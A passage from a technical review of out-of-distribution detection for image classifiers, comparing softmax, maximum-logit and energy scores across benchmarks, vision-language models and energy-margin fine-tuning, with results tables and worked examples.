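| Training data | OOD images | MSP | MSP, fitted T | Energy |
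|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.03% | 88.09% | 87.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.73% | 90.97% | 91.21% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.27% | 80.90% | 80.91% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.76% | 78.74% | 79.77% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.34% | 83.69% | 82.50% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.13% | 90.82% | 90.86% |
| ImageNet | Near | 76.02% | 77.14% | 75.89% |
| ImageNet | Far | 85.23% | 87.56% | 89.47% |

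Energy beats the MSP on far OOD images in all four benchmarks, but the MSP beats energy on near OOD images in three of them. Most of the differences are under one point. On CIFAR-10 they are no larger than the variation between training runs, which has standard deviations of 0.25 to 0.92 points. The maximum logit performs close to energy throughout, with AUROCs on near OOD images of 87.52%, 81.05%, 82.90% and 76.46%, in the order of the table.

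The fitted-temperature column matters for the density claim because temperature scaling uses one number for all images and computes the score from softmax probabilities alone. On far OOD images, it recovers more than half of energy's lead over the MSP for ImageNet (2.33 of 4.24 points) and almost all of it for ImageNet-200. On near OOD images, it beats energy in three benchmarks and ties in the fourth. Much of energy's advantage over the MSP therefore doesn't depend on information that the softmax discards, and comparing energy with the uncorrected MSP makes it look better than it is.

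Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet sets into near and far by how well detectors performed on them, so "far" means "easy for existing detectors" and the labels don't independently measure distance. The ImageNet results therefore don't establish that energy works well on distant images and poorly on close ones. For the CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues sorted the sets by content, and the MSP's advantage on near images appears on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100.

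The benchmarks also don't isolate the effect of the number of classes. Energy's lead on far OOD images is 0.48 points with 10 classes (95.06% classifier accuracy), 2.01 with 100 (77.25%), 0.73 with 200 (86.37%) and 4.24 with 1,000 (76.18%). The lead is larger wherever accuracy is lower, but it doesn't always grow with the number of classes. This is only a correlation across four benchmarks, whose networks and image sizes also vary. ImageNet-200 and the full ImageNet share OOD sets, but the ImageNet-200 comparison used a ResNet-18 and the full ImageNet comparison used a ResNet-50.

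### New classes without a change of style

An OOD photograph may show a class that the classifier never learned (semantic shift), or it may look different from the training images because of its source, style or quality (covariate shift). Most OOD sets mix the two. A collection of wildlife photographs, for example, contains new species and has its own typical framing and backgrounds.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, built a test set with as little covariate shift as possible. Most ImageNet classifiers learn 1,000 classes from a larger collection of about 21,000 categories. Yang and colleagues took their OOD images from the rest of that collection, which was gathered in the same way. They removed any category that contains a training class or belongs to one. They also removed all living things, because their categories overlap in confusing ways, and classes that people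 can't reliably tell apart, such as violas and violins. After 26 hours of manual selection and review, they had 31,807 images in 637 classes.

They then compared nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives average AUROCs for the three logit scores. OpenImage-O is a set of general photographs from a different source.

| Images to accept | Images to reject | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
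|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | OpenImage-O | 84.6% | 87.9% | 87.6% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-OOD | 79.8% | 80.5% | 79.9% |
| Corrupted ImageNet images | ImageNet-OOD | 55.5% | 52.3% | 51.5% |
| Artistic renditions of ImageNet classes | ImageNet-OOD | 48.0% | 40.4% | 38.9% |
| Sketches of ImageNet classes | ImageNet-OOD | 46.4% | 41.0% | 39.9% |

Energy beats the MSP by 3.0 points on OpenImage-O but by only 0.1 on ImageNet-OOD, where no other detector beats the MSP by a full point. Both comparisons used the same networks and familiar images, so the difference comes from the OOD images.

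In the last three rows, the detector has to accept unusual pictures of known classes and reject ordinary photographs of new ones. All three scores do badly, and energy does worst. It gives a sketch of a known class a higher score than a photograph of a new class in only 39.9% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues warn that existing detectors tend to flag altered images of known classes. When they added such images to the known-class images in their ImageNet benchmark, the MSP's AUROC on near OOD images fell from 76.02% to 60.79%.

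Yang and colleagues also tested whether distance from ImageNet explains the difference between style and class. They used a separate network, trained without labels on other photographs, to measure how far each test image was from its nearest ImageNet image. They sorted the artistic renditions and ImageNet-OOD by this distance into 100 groups each and scored the groups with a ResNet-50. Detection improved with distance, and the trend looked stronger for energy than for the MSP. This is the most direct evidence that energy's advantage grows with distance. But at the same distance, energy flagged the renditions more readily than the new classes, and the difference was statistically significant.

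A single photograph of an ostrich shows the same sensitivity. The classifier identified the bird with about 100% confidence, and the photograph's energy score ranked it as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD images. After Yang and colleagues zoomed in on the bird, the classifier still correctly identified it as an ostrich with 98% confidence, higher than its confidence on 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD images, but the energy score ranked the photograph above only 83.7% of them.

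Some of this sensitivity doesn't require training. Yang and colleagues ran seven detectors on five ResNet-50s with random weights. An untrained network hasn't been fitted to any images, so every AUROC should be close to 50%. It was for ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors rated blurred photographs as less familiar than ordinary ImageNet images and noisy ones as more familiar. A detector can therefore respond to blur or noise for reasons unrelated to the distribution of the training data.

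Yang and colleagues also examined the maximum logit's 0.7-point lead over the MSP on ImageNet-OOD by comparing how the two scores ranked each kind of image. Both ranked the OOD images almost identically, and the MSP was slightly better at ranking correctly classified ImageNet images high. The maximum logit gained its lead by ranking misclassified ImageNet images higher than the MSP did.

This is an improvement if the detector is meant to find new classes, but not if it is meant to prevent wrong answers. When Yang and colleagues counted misclassified images as ones to reject, the MSP scored highest on ImageNet-OOD with 86.9%, followed by the maximum logit with 84.1% and energy with 83.1%. The MSP beat both other scores in this setting on all five dataset combinations.

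### Architecture and training

Shijo and colleagues found a different winner by FPR95 on each of three networks. Those three are part of a comparison of six, ranging from a MobileNetV3 with 5.5 million parameters to two large vision transformers with 304 million each. The table gives AUROC followed by FPR95, averaged over six OOD sets for ImageNet.

| Network | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
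| ResNet-50d | 75.70% / 77.82% | 74.76% / 80.26% | 73.90% / 86.06% |
| MobileNetV3 | 77.64% / 74.95% | 83.17% / 66.39% | 83.61% / 64.33% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 81.87% / 56.76% | 79.06% / 55.93% | 75.96% / 63.70% |
| Vision Transformer | 85.85% / 45.21% | 83.21% / 39.92% | 81.38% / 40.86% |
| Swin Transformer | 83.68% / 54.19% | 83.56% / 47.94% | 82.18% / 48.67% |
| Eva | 87.98% / 40.88% | 87.58% / 36.63% | 86.92% / 34.78% |
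| Average | 82.12% / 58.30% | 81.89% / 54.51% | 80.66% / 56.40% |

The best-performing score on these networks depends largely on the measure. On average, the MSP has the best AUROC and the worst FPR95. It has the highest AUROC on five of the six networks but the lowest FPR95 only on ResNet-50d. On all three transformers, energy has a better FPR95 than the MSP but a worse AUROC, as it did for textures on CIFAR-10.

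For each of the first two networks, the measures agree on whether the MSP or energy is better, but the better score differs between the networks. Replacing the MSP with energy raises FPR95 by 8.2 points on ResNet-50d and lowers it by 10.6 points on MobileNetV3. Both are convolutional networks for the same 1,000 classes, and their accuracies are nearly equal (77.22% and 77.90%), so neither the number of classes nor accuracy can explain the reversal.

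Architecture might explain the contrast between the two studies' results, but this comparison can't show that it does. Shijo and colleagues downloaded their networks from a public library, and such networks differ in training as well as design. ResNet-50d is also only a modest variation on ResNet-50, for which Burapacheep and Li found a clear advantage for energy on far OOD images. The OOD sets in the two studies overlap only partly, which may account for some of the contrast, and differences in training may also contribute.

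Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of training in a more controlled way, keeping the architecture fixed and varying how the training procedure altered the images. The test involves energy only indirectly, because they report these results for the MSP and for ASH, which computes energy from altered features. On ImageNet-200, RegMixup, which adds blends of pairs of training images, raised the MSP's AUROC on near OOD images from 83.34% to 84.13% and lowered ASH's from 82.38% to 79.38%. On the full ImageNet, AugMix, which mixes several distorted copies of an image, raised ASH's AUROC by 3.99 points and the MSP's by 1.47. In both cases, the score that was already ahead increased its lead. The training recipe can therefore change the size of the gap between two scores, but these results don't show the exact effect on plain energy.

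*One Model, Many Behaviors*, a January 2026 study, focuses on training strategy. It notes that earlier work linking detection to classification accuracy also varied the architecture and relied mainly on the MSP or a few other baselines. A link found for the MSP need not hold for energy, as ResNet-50d and MobileNetV3 illustrate.

The amount of training data can also change which detector does better. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) tested the MSP and three other detectors, but not energy, on 16 pairs of a training set and an OOD set. One of the detectors, ODIN, was the MSP at a temperature of 1,000 in this experiment. Another, the Mahalanobis score, measures how far an image's features are from the nearest class average, allowing for the spread of the features. The Mahalanobis score had a higher AUROC than ODIN on 12 of the 16 pairs with all the training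 data, but on only 3 with a tenth of it.

No detector won on every pair in either setting. Tajwar and colleagues argue that this inconsistency is fundamental, using two artificial two-dimensional datasets. In the first, the OOD points lie far beyond one of the two classes, on the side away from the boundary between them. A linear classifier is more confident there than on in-distribution data, so the MSP's AUROC is 0%, while the distance to the nearest training point gives 100%. In the second, the OOD points lie near the boundary and close to a few stray training points. The MSP's AUROC is then 100%, and the distance score's is 32.5%.

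Energy would probably fail on the first dataset too, because with two classes and a constant sum of logits, it ranks inputs exactly as the MSP does. Energy could outperform the MSP on a different dataset, but none of the logit scores can be best for every kind of OOD input.

Results also differ between networks. Tajwar and colleagues' ResNet-34 detected house numbers with an MSP AUROC of 95.0% when trained on all of CIFAR-10, compared with 91.89% for Liu and colleagues' wide residual network. This three-point gap is larger than the one-point average gain in AUROC that Liu and colleagues got by switching to energy.

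Recent papers still treat the three scores as baselines. *TriScore*, from October 2026, compares its own detector with 15 others, including all three, on two convolutional networks and two transformers. *CORE* (2026) describes logit scores as the group of detectors whose results vary least between architectures. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that ASH and a similar method, both among the best on ResNet-50, lost much of their performance on transformers. Even so, which logit score performs best can change from network to network.

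### Vision-language models

Vision-language models such as CLIP can do zero-shot classification, which means classifying images without training on the classes in question. They turn images and text into vectors, and the logit of a class is the similarity between the image's vector and the vector of the class name. MCM, a common detector for these models, scores an image by the largest softmax probability computed from these similarities.

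Two papers from late 2025 compare scores on CLIP with ImageNet classes. In *ΔEnergy* (2025), the average AUROC over four far OOD sets was 74.98% for the MSP, 88.82% for the maximum logit and 88.48% for energy. Energy's 13.5-point lead over the MSP is far larger than on most ordinary classifiers, but MCM, another softmax score, reached 90.76%. *ClusterMine* (2025) also found MCM ahead of the maximum logit, averaging 92.46% to the maximum logit's 89.65% over six OOD sets on a larger CLIP model. The maximum logit did better only on ImageNet-OOD.

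*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compared zero-shot detectors on many more sets of known classes and concluded that the detectors' rankings don't carry over from one set to another. Energy is an extreme case. The table gives AUROCs.

| Known classes | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | MCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.4% | 84.2% | 37.0% | 85.7% |
| ImageNet-200 | 92.1% | 93.3% | 38.9% | 93.6% |
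| CIFAR-10 | 96.7% | 96.8% | 54.3% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.2% | 93.0% | 53.8% | 91.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 85.5% | 99.2% | 99.3% | 89.0% |
| Bird species | 90.9% | 99.3% | 90.2% | 98.4% |
| Food | 95.0% | 98.4% | 95.6% | 97.3% |

Energy scores do worse than random guessing on both ImageNet sets and about as well as guessing on both CIFAR sets. On handwritten digits, energy is the best score by a tenth of a point. The number of classes doesn't explain these differences, because CIFAR-10 and the digit set both have ten.

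The scale of the logits may be part of the reason. CLIP multiplies its similarities, which lie between −1 and 1, by about 100 before the softmax. Suppose an image of a known class has a similarity of 0.30 to its own class name and 0.15 to each of 999 others, while an OOD image has 0.25 to the best-matching name and 0.18 to the rest. With the factor of 100, the negative energies are 30.00 and 25.65, and the known image correctly scores higher. Without it, they are 7.058 and 7.088, and the OOD image scores higher. Without the scaling, energy depends mainly on the average similarity to all the class names, so one matching name among a thousand barely affects it. The maximum logit ranks the two images correctly at either scale.

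If *ΔEnergy* used scaled similarities and *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* used unscaled ones, that would explain why energy stays close to the maximum logit in the first and falls far below it in the second. Computing energy at several scales on one model would test this. Liu and colleagues' advice to set T = 1 came from classifiers whose logits differed by several units. On a vision-language model, the effect of setting T = 1 depends on how the similarities have already been scaled.

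## Experiments on what raises or lowers the energy

The scale of the logits varies between images as well as between models. For a classifier with a linear last layer, each logit is

f_k(x) = ‖w_k‖ · ‖h(x)‖ · cos θ_k + b_k

where ‖h(x)‖ is the length, or norm, of the feature vector, ‖w_k‖ is the length of class k's weight vector, and θ_k is the angle between them. The weights and biases are the same for every image, so two images can have different energies only if their features differ in length or direction.

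### Feature length

If the biases are zero, multiplying the feature vector by a factor s multiplies every logit by s, so s has the same effect as the inverse temperature β. At s = 0, the negative energy changes with s at a rate equal to the mean of the unscaled logits, and this rate never falls as s grows. If that mean is zero, as it roughly is after standard training, lengthening the feature vector always lowers the energy.

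| Feature length | Logits | MSP | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0, 0) | 0.333 | 1.10 |
| Half | (2, −1, −1) | 0.909 | 2.09 |
| Original | (4, −2, −2) | 0.995 | 4.00 |
| Double | (8, −4, −4) | 1.000 | 8.00 |

The MSP hardly changes between the last two rows, while the negative energy doubles.

Cross-entropy favors long logit vectors because, once a classifier gets an example right, multiplying all its logits by a number above 1 raises the correct class's probability and lowers the loss. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, tracked the length of these vectors as a network trained on CIFAR-10. The vectors grew longer for CIFAR-10 images and also for images of house numbers, which were not in the training data.

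They then divided each logit vector by its length inside the loss, so that training could no longer lower the loss by making the vector longer. The average FPR95 of the MSP over six OOD sets fell from 49.52% to 15.65%. The test score still uses the undivided logits, so the improvement could come from better directions, from lengths that the loss no longer constrains, or from both.

### Why familiar images might have longer features

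Park, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explain feature length as the maximum logit of a hidden classifier. They measure length as the sum of the absolute feature values. The hidden classifier replaces each weight connecting a feature to a class with its sign, +1 or −1. For the features (3, 0, 2), a class with signs (+1, −1, +1) gets a hidden logit of 3 − 0 + 2 = 5, which equals the length, while a class with signs (−1, +1, +1) gets −1. The length equals the largest hidden logit whenever the active features are exactly those with a plus sign for the predicted class, which training tends to produce.

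This doesn't prove that OOD images have shorter features, because Park and colleagues' corollary assumes that the hidden classifier's largest logit is low enough on those images, which is much the same claim.

Their experiments with labels are more informative. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the normal labels, with random binary labels, with a separate label for every image, and with one label for all images. Feature length separated the training images from OOD images in every case except the last, where the network had no classes to tell apart. With random labels, however, feature length did not separate CIFAR-10 test images from OOD images. Training and test images come from the same distribution, so a score that followed input density should be similar for both. Feature length instead reflected which images that network had memorized.

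Park and colleagues also compared several scores on the same networks. The table gives AUROC followed by FPR95, averaged over four OOD sets for ImageNet and five for CIFAR-10.

| Score | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature length | 57.99% / 95.22% | 92.40% / 43.00% |
| Length divided by number of active features | 92.32% / 31.59% | 94.90% / 30.10% |
| Negative energy | 90.42% / 39.62% | 86.7% / 47.2% |
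| Divergence from uniform | 90.42% / 39.63% | 90.4% / 42.2% |

On ImageNet, feature length alone detects OOD images little better than guessing, so it can't explain why energy works there. The score in the second row, the average value of the active features, does much better because OOD images activate more features, but more weakly.

The last row tests whether the mean logit helps detection. If Park and colleagues compute the divergence from the uniform distribution to the softmax, their score equals the negative energy minus the mean logit and a constant. On ImageNet, this score and the negative energy have the same AUROC to two decimals on all four OOD sets, as they would if the mean logit were the same for every input. On CIFAR-10, removing the mean logit, which is the one part of the energy that the softmax discards, raises the AUROC on all five sets.

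Familiar images don't always have longer features than OOD images. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports feature lengths that violate the assumption behind Park and colleagues' score, and suggests that such scores may need special training. When the OOD features shrank to about half their length, the Mahalanobis distance accepted every OOD image, whereas the energy score would reject more of them if the mean logit were zero.

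The choice of layer matters too. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) measures the feature norm in the block of layers that best separates training images from artificial outliers made from those images. This block need not be the last one.

### Missing familiar features

According to the familiarity hypothesis, each feature responds to a pattern that helped to classify the training images. A new kind of object contains fewer of these patterns, so its features are weaker and its logits lower. The score would then reflect the absence of familiar patterns rather than the presence of new ones.

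The main tests of the hypothesis used the maximum logit, which is close to the negative energy when predictions are confident. In a classifier trained on six of the CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes activated about ten features above 1, while images of the other four classes activated about six. This is compatible with Park and colleagues' finding because unfamiliar images can activate many features weakly and few strongly.

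Another test used photographs with outlined objects. Blurring an object changes the values of the features that depend on it, which shows which features those are. In the photograph of a new object with the lowest maximum logit, that logit was 7.53 points below its usual value. Weak responses from features that normally detect the predicted class accounted for 6.23 of those points.

If the hypothesis is right, hiding a known object should also make its image look unfamiliar. Blurring the known objects reduced the AUROC from 67.1% to 54.0%. More varied training should also provide more useful features. Adding 80 auxiliary classes to a classifier of ten CIFAR-100 classes raised the AUROC for detecting ten new classes from 75.7% to 88.6%, although the score used only the original ten logits.

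If the hypothesis is right, a photograph of a dog beside an unknown object should get a high score, because the dog activates all the usual features. A new class that shares most of its features with a known one should also pass as known. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this second problem the "familiarity trap".

### Changes that the last layer ignores

A new object may also activate features that the last layer doesn't use. Suppose there are three features and two classes, with weight vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The feature vectors (4, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 9) both give the logits (4, 1), so they have the same energy, maximum logit and MSP.

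*FEVER-OOD* analyzes these blind directions, which form the null space of the last layer. A layer with 128 features and ten classes has at least 118 independent blind directions. With 100 classes it has at least 28, although the paper gives 18. Some other directions are nearly blind. The smallest nonzero singular value of the weight matrix is the lowest factor by which the layer scales a change perpendicular to the null space. If that factor is 0.1, moving the features by 5 units can change the logit vector by only 0.5, and the energy then changes by at most 0.5.

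The proposed remedies are an extra linear layer that reduces the number of features and a penalty that increases the smallest singular value. The table gives the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 for VOS, a method that trains a classifier's energy on artificial outliers.

| Features entering last layer | Blind directions | FPR95 | FPR95 with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (no extra layer) | 118 | 33.30% | 29.16% |
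| 96 | 86 | 29.89% | 25.48% |
| 64 | 54 | 31.20% | 27.92% |
| 32 | 22 | 35.65% | 31.17% |
| 10 | 0 | 37.18% | 35.99% |

The last row is the worst, but it would be the best if blind directions were the main problem. Removing them all also made VOS slightly worse on CIFAR-100 (73.02% against 72.44%). On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, removing them all improved a different method, Dream-OOD, lowering its FPR95 from 39.98% to 35.60%.

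The extra layer may not remove the blind spot. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, so together they still map 128 features to ten logits, and feature changes along at least 118 directions have no effect on the logits. The extra layer only moves this loss of information one step earlier, so any improvement must come from how it changes training.

The penalty helps in every row of the table, but each result uses the best of several penalty strengths and a single random seed. On the ImageNet subset, applying the penalty to an already trained last layer raised FPR95 to 65.90%. A larger singular value guarantees a larger change in the logits, but not in the energy. For example, the logits (4, 1, 1) and (3, 3.617, 1) are far apart, but both have a negative energy of 4.095.

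### Classifiers trained on one kind of image

Blind directions should matter most when all the training images look alike. A classifier of tissue samples never has to distinguish tissue from satellite photographs, so cross-entropy gives it no reason to keep the features that would do so. *Beyond the Class Subspace* proves that, under certain conditions, the average gap between the energies of familiar and OOD images is at most

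‖W‖ · ε + η · τ

Here ε is the distance between the two kinds of image within the feature directions that separate the classes, and τ is the typical size of the features outside those directions. ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the last layer scales a change in any direction, and η is the largest factor for changes in the outside directions. With ‖W‖ = 2, ε = 0.1, η = 0.05 and τ = 1, the average gap can't exceed 0.25. A similar bound holds for the MSP. The result depends heavily on the assumption that ε is small, meaning that OOD images have features close to those of in-distribution images in the directions to which the last layer is sensitive.

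The experiments used ResNet-50 networks trained on eight narrow datasets, including tissue samples, satellite images, food and yoga poses. FPR95 here is the share of familiar images rejected when the threshold catches 95% of OOD images, which is the opposite of its meaning elsewhere.

| Score | Images from other domains | New classes from the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.31% | 73.01% |
| Energy | 52.69% | 73.92% |
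| Mahalanobis distance | 25.55% | 70.12% |
| Mahalanobis distance on DINOv2 features | 1.09% | 81.21% |

The Mahalanobis distance makes half as many errors as energy on images from other domains, using the same networks. The features therefore still contain domain information that is missing from the logits. Direct measurements also support this, since OOD images had larger feature components outside the main class directions than familiar images did in 38 of 40 splits of the data.

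DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels on varied images, separates the domains almost perfectly but is the worst at finding new classes within a domain. Training the ResNet-50s to predict the class-independent part of DINOv2's features lowered the error on other domains to 41.73% for energy and 13.94% for the Mahalanobis distance.

*CORE* uses some of the neglected information without retraining. It splits the feature vector into a part parallel to the predicted class's weight vector and a perpendicular remainder. For familiar images of one class, the remainders tend to point in a similar direction, which can be estimated from about 13 training images per class. CORE measures how closely a new image's remainder matches that direction, puts this measure and the energy score on a common scale, and adds them.

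Over five combinations of network and training data, the average AUROC was 80.6% for energy, 84.9% for CORE, and 83.6% for Mahalanobis distance on features scaled to unit length. Other ways of using the features can therefore achieve most of CORE's improvement over energy. The remainder is perpendicular to only one class's weights, so it can still affect the logits of all the other classes, and through them the energy. This makes the claim that logit scores don't depend on the remainder too strong.

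### Constant class offsets

Some classes may have higher logits than others on almost every image. Unlike a logit shift, this offset is specific to a class and the same for all inputs. *TriScore* argues that it mixes a fixed property of the classifier with the evidence about a particular image. It therefore subtracts each class's average logit over a set of familiar images before computing the energy.

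Suppose the average logits are (2, 0, 0):

| Image | Logits | Negative energy | After subtracting averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 0, 0) | 6.00 | 4.04 |
| B | (0, 5, 0) | 5.01 | 5.01 |

Image A looks more familiar only because its class usually has high logits, and subtracting each class's average logit reverses the order. With a linear last layer, the average logit of class k is w_k · h̄ + b_k, where h̄ is the average feature vector. The corrected logit is therefore w_k · (h(x) − h̄), which has no bias term and measures features from their average instead of from zero.

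TriScore combines this energy with two other signals, and in its ablations the new version of each signal improved on its closest predecessor. The correction requires familiar images that are representative of those the system will receive, because a different mix of classes would give different averages.

### An inverted score in survival models

In some models, the energy score ranks inputs the wrong way round. In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models that predict from CT scans how long cancer patients will live or remain free of a recurrence. They trained the models on scans made with one range of scanner settings and treated scans made with other settings as OOD. Each test compared 100 familiar scans with 100 OOD scans, and the results are averages over four outcomes.

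| Scanner setting that changed | AUROC of energy |
|---|---|
| Pixel spacing | 39.38% |
| Exposure time | 38.07% |
| Slice thickness | 45.94% |
| X-ray tube current | 42.01% |

All four are below 50%, so familiar scans tended to have the higher energy. The structure of the model suggests why. It divides the future into intervals and computes a logit for the event happening in each one, while the logit for no event by the end is always zero. By the softmax formula, the probability of no event is exp(0) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is exp(E). If the detector uses these logits, then

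−E = −log(probability of no event by the end)

The energy score is then a measure of predicted risk. A patient with logits (−3, −1, 0) has a 70.5% chance of no event and a negative energy of 0.35. A patient with logits (3, 1, 0) has a 4.2% chance of no event and a negative energy of 3.17, and so counts as more familiar only because the prognosis is worse.

On this reading, the inverted AUROCs mean that the models tended to predict higher risk for the OOD scans. Zhao and colleagues propose HazardDev instead, which adds up how far a patient's predicted risk in each interval exceeds the training average, and they report that it is more robust. But HazardDev also ranks patients by risk, in the opposite direction from the energy score. Reversing the energy score would raise its average AUROC from 41.35% to only 58.65%, and the reversed score would fail if a scanner change lowered the predicted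 risk.

### Whether detectors ask the right question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that failures like these have a common cause. A detector should determine whether an input comes from another distribution, but scores based on logits measure how uncertain the classifier is about the label, and scores based on features measure how unusual the features are. For example, training a classifier to tell cats from dogs doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes either from an airplane.

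Li and colleagues tested both ways in which label uncertainty can mislead about whether an image is in-distribution. Some ImageNet photographs are in-distribution but show objects from several classes, so their correct label is uncertain. The AUROC for distinguishing them from images of new classes was only about 60%. Conversely, pictures of striped textures are OOD for an ImageNet classifier, but logit scores hardly separated them from in-distribution images. Stripes may be a familiar feature because ImageNet's classes include zebras. Across 14 networks, the average FPR95 of the logit scores, including energy, was over 60%.

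The description fits the MSP better than the negative energy, which rises when two classes tie. Negative energy comes closer to measuring how strongly the features support at least one class. The criticism still applies to such a measure, because an airplane can have features that strongly support "dog".

Li and colleagues reject density as the answer too. In their example, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centered on 0 and OOD inputs follow one centered on 2, both with variance 1. The true density of familiar inputs ranks all inputs by distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Ranking them from left to right gives 92.1%, the best possible, but corresponds to a badly wrong density model centered far to the left. They found the same conflict in the features of a ResNet-50, where making a density model fit the ImageNet features less well steadily improved detection.

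To estimate how well any detector could do, they trained a linear classifier on both familiar and OOD features. Even with features from a very large DINOv2 network, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points below perfect. They call this error irreducible, but a nonlinear classifier might reduce it. The best standard detector did worse than the linear classifier, so the features held information that none of the scores used.

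The argument shows only that logit scores aren't guaranteed to work. Li and colleagues accept that the scores sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks, and they recommend pretraining on many classes as a useful but incomplete remedy. Their recommendation is consistent with the large improvement from auxiliary classes in the tests of the familiarity hypothesis.

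## Fine-tuning a classifier with energy margins

Cross-entropy leaves the energy undetermined, but an extra loss term can constrain it. Liu and colleagues proposed one alongside their energy score. They fine-tune a trained classifier on its original training images and a large set of auxiliary outlier images. The term pushes the energy of training images below a margin, m_in, and the energy of outliers above a higher margin, m_out.

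### The loss

For a training image x_in with label y and an outlier x_out, the loss is

loss = −log p(y | x_in) + λ · [max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²]

The training loss has three terms, each averaged over its own set of images. The first is the usual cross-entropy. The other two are squared hinge terms, which are zero on the correct side of the margin and grow with the square of the distance from it on the wrong side.

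Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and trained for 10 epochs, with 128 training images and 256 outliers in each batch. They chose the margins that gave the lowest FPR95 on validation data, which were m_in = −23 and m_out = −5 for CIFAR-10, and m_in = −27 and m_out = −5 for CIFAR-100. These values come from the paper's appendix. The main text swaps the two lists of candidates, giving −3, −5 and −7 for m_in and −15, −19, −23 and −27 for m_out. With the margins swapped, an image with an energy of −10 would add nothing to the loss whether it was a training image or an outlier, so the loss would not create a gap between the two groups' energies.

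Suppose a training image has an energy of −11.19 and an outlier has one of −7.11, like the CIFAR-10 image and the house number in Liu and colleagues' example. The training image is 11.81 above its margin, for a penalty of 139.5. The outlier is 2.11 below its margin, for a penalty of 4.5. Multiplying the sum by λ gives 14.4. If the classifier is as confident as in the example, the cross-entropy is close to zero and the energy terms make up nearly all of the loss.

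Outlier Exposure, an earlier method by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, trains the classifier to give an outlier the same probability for every class, and then uses the MSP to detect outliers. It constrains the differences between an outlier's logits, while the energy margin constrains their overall level. Ten logits of 20 would satisfy Outlier Exposure perfectly, but their energy is −22.3, far below m_out. One logit of 4 and nine of 0 have an energy of −4.15, which satisfies the energy margin, but their MSP is still 0.86.

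### The first results

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the same networks with both methods, using the same outliers, learning rate and batch sizes. The results are averages over the six OOD sets from their earlier comparison.

| Training data | Method | FPR95 | AUROC | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Energy, no fine-tuning | 33.01% | 91.88% | 5.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier Exposure | 8.53% | 98.30% | 5.32% |
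| CIFAR-10 | Energy margins | 3.32% | 98.92% | 4.87% |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy, no fine-tuning | 73.60% | 79.56% | 24.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier Exposure | 58.10% | 85.19% | 24.30% |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy margins | 47.55% | 88.46% | 24.58% |

Energy margins and Outlier Exposure both improve greatly on the untuned score, and energy margins do better. On CIFAR-100, more than half of their lead comes from the house-numbers test set, where FPR95 is 28.97% with energy margins and 65.91% with Outlier Exposure. Their lead averages 5.3 points over the other five sets.

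Each result comes from a single training run with a fixed seed. Liu and colleagues averaged over ten random batches of test images, but this doesn't show how much the results would change if they trained again.

The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. Its creators withdrew it after Birhane and Prabhu reported offensive images in it, so later work has needed other outliers.

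### What an ideal tuned energy measures

Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what the loss would produce in an ideal network, one that could give every input whatever logits minimize the expected loss. Let p(in | x) be the probability that x came from the training data rather than the outliers, if both sources were equally likely beforehand:

p(in | x) = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + p_out(x))

Here p_in and p_out are the densities of the two sets. They have equal weight because the loss averages over each set separately, even though each batch has twice as many outliers as in-distribution examples.

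The cross-entropy and the energy terms don't compete in an ideal network. A logit shift can give the input any energy without changing the cross-entropy, so the energy can be whatever minimizes the energy terms alone. Writing p for p(in | x), their expected value at x is proportional to

p · max(0, E − m_in)² + (1 − p) · max(0, m_out − E)²

Assume that p is strictly between 0 and 1. If E is below m_in, only the outlier term is nonzero, and raising E reduces it. If E is above m_out, only the training term is nonzero, and lowering E reduces it. The minimum must therefore lie between the margins, where the derivative with respect to E is

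2p(E − m_in) − 2(1 − p)(m_out − E) = 2[E − p · m_in − (1 − p) · m_out]

Setting this to zero gives E = p · m_in + (1 − p) · m_out, a weighted average of the two margins. The second derivative is 2, so this is a minimum. Rearranging gives their Theorem 3:

−E(x) = p(in | x) · (m_out − m_in) − m_out

With margins of −23 and −5, the score is 18p + 5, where p is the chance that an input came from the training data and not from the chosen outliers. The score is 5 when the input is certainly an outlier, 14 when the two sources are equally likely, and 23 when it is certainly a training image. (If p is exactly 0 or 1, any energy beyond the corresponding margin is equally good.) The tuned energy is therefore a rescaled estimate of p, and a discriminator trained on the same two sets would ideally rank inputs in the same order.

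This differs from a log density, as three inputs with made-up densities show:

| Input | p_in(x) | p_out(x) | log p_in(x) | p(in \| x) | Ideal tuned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.080 | 0.020 | −2.53 | 0.80 | 19.4 |
| B | 0.008 | 0.002 | −4.83 | 0.80 | 19.4 |
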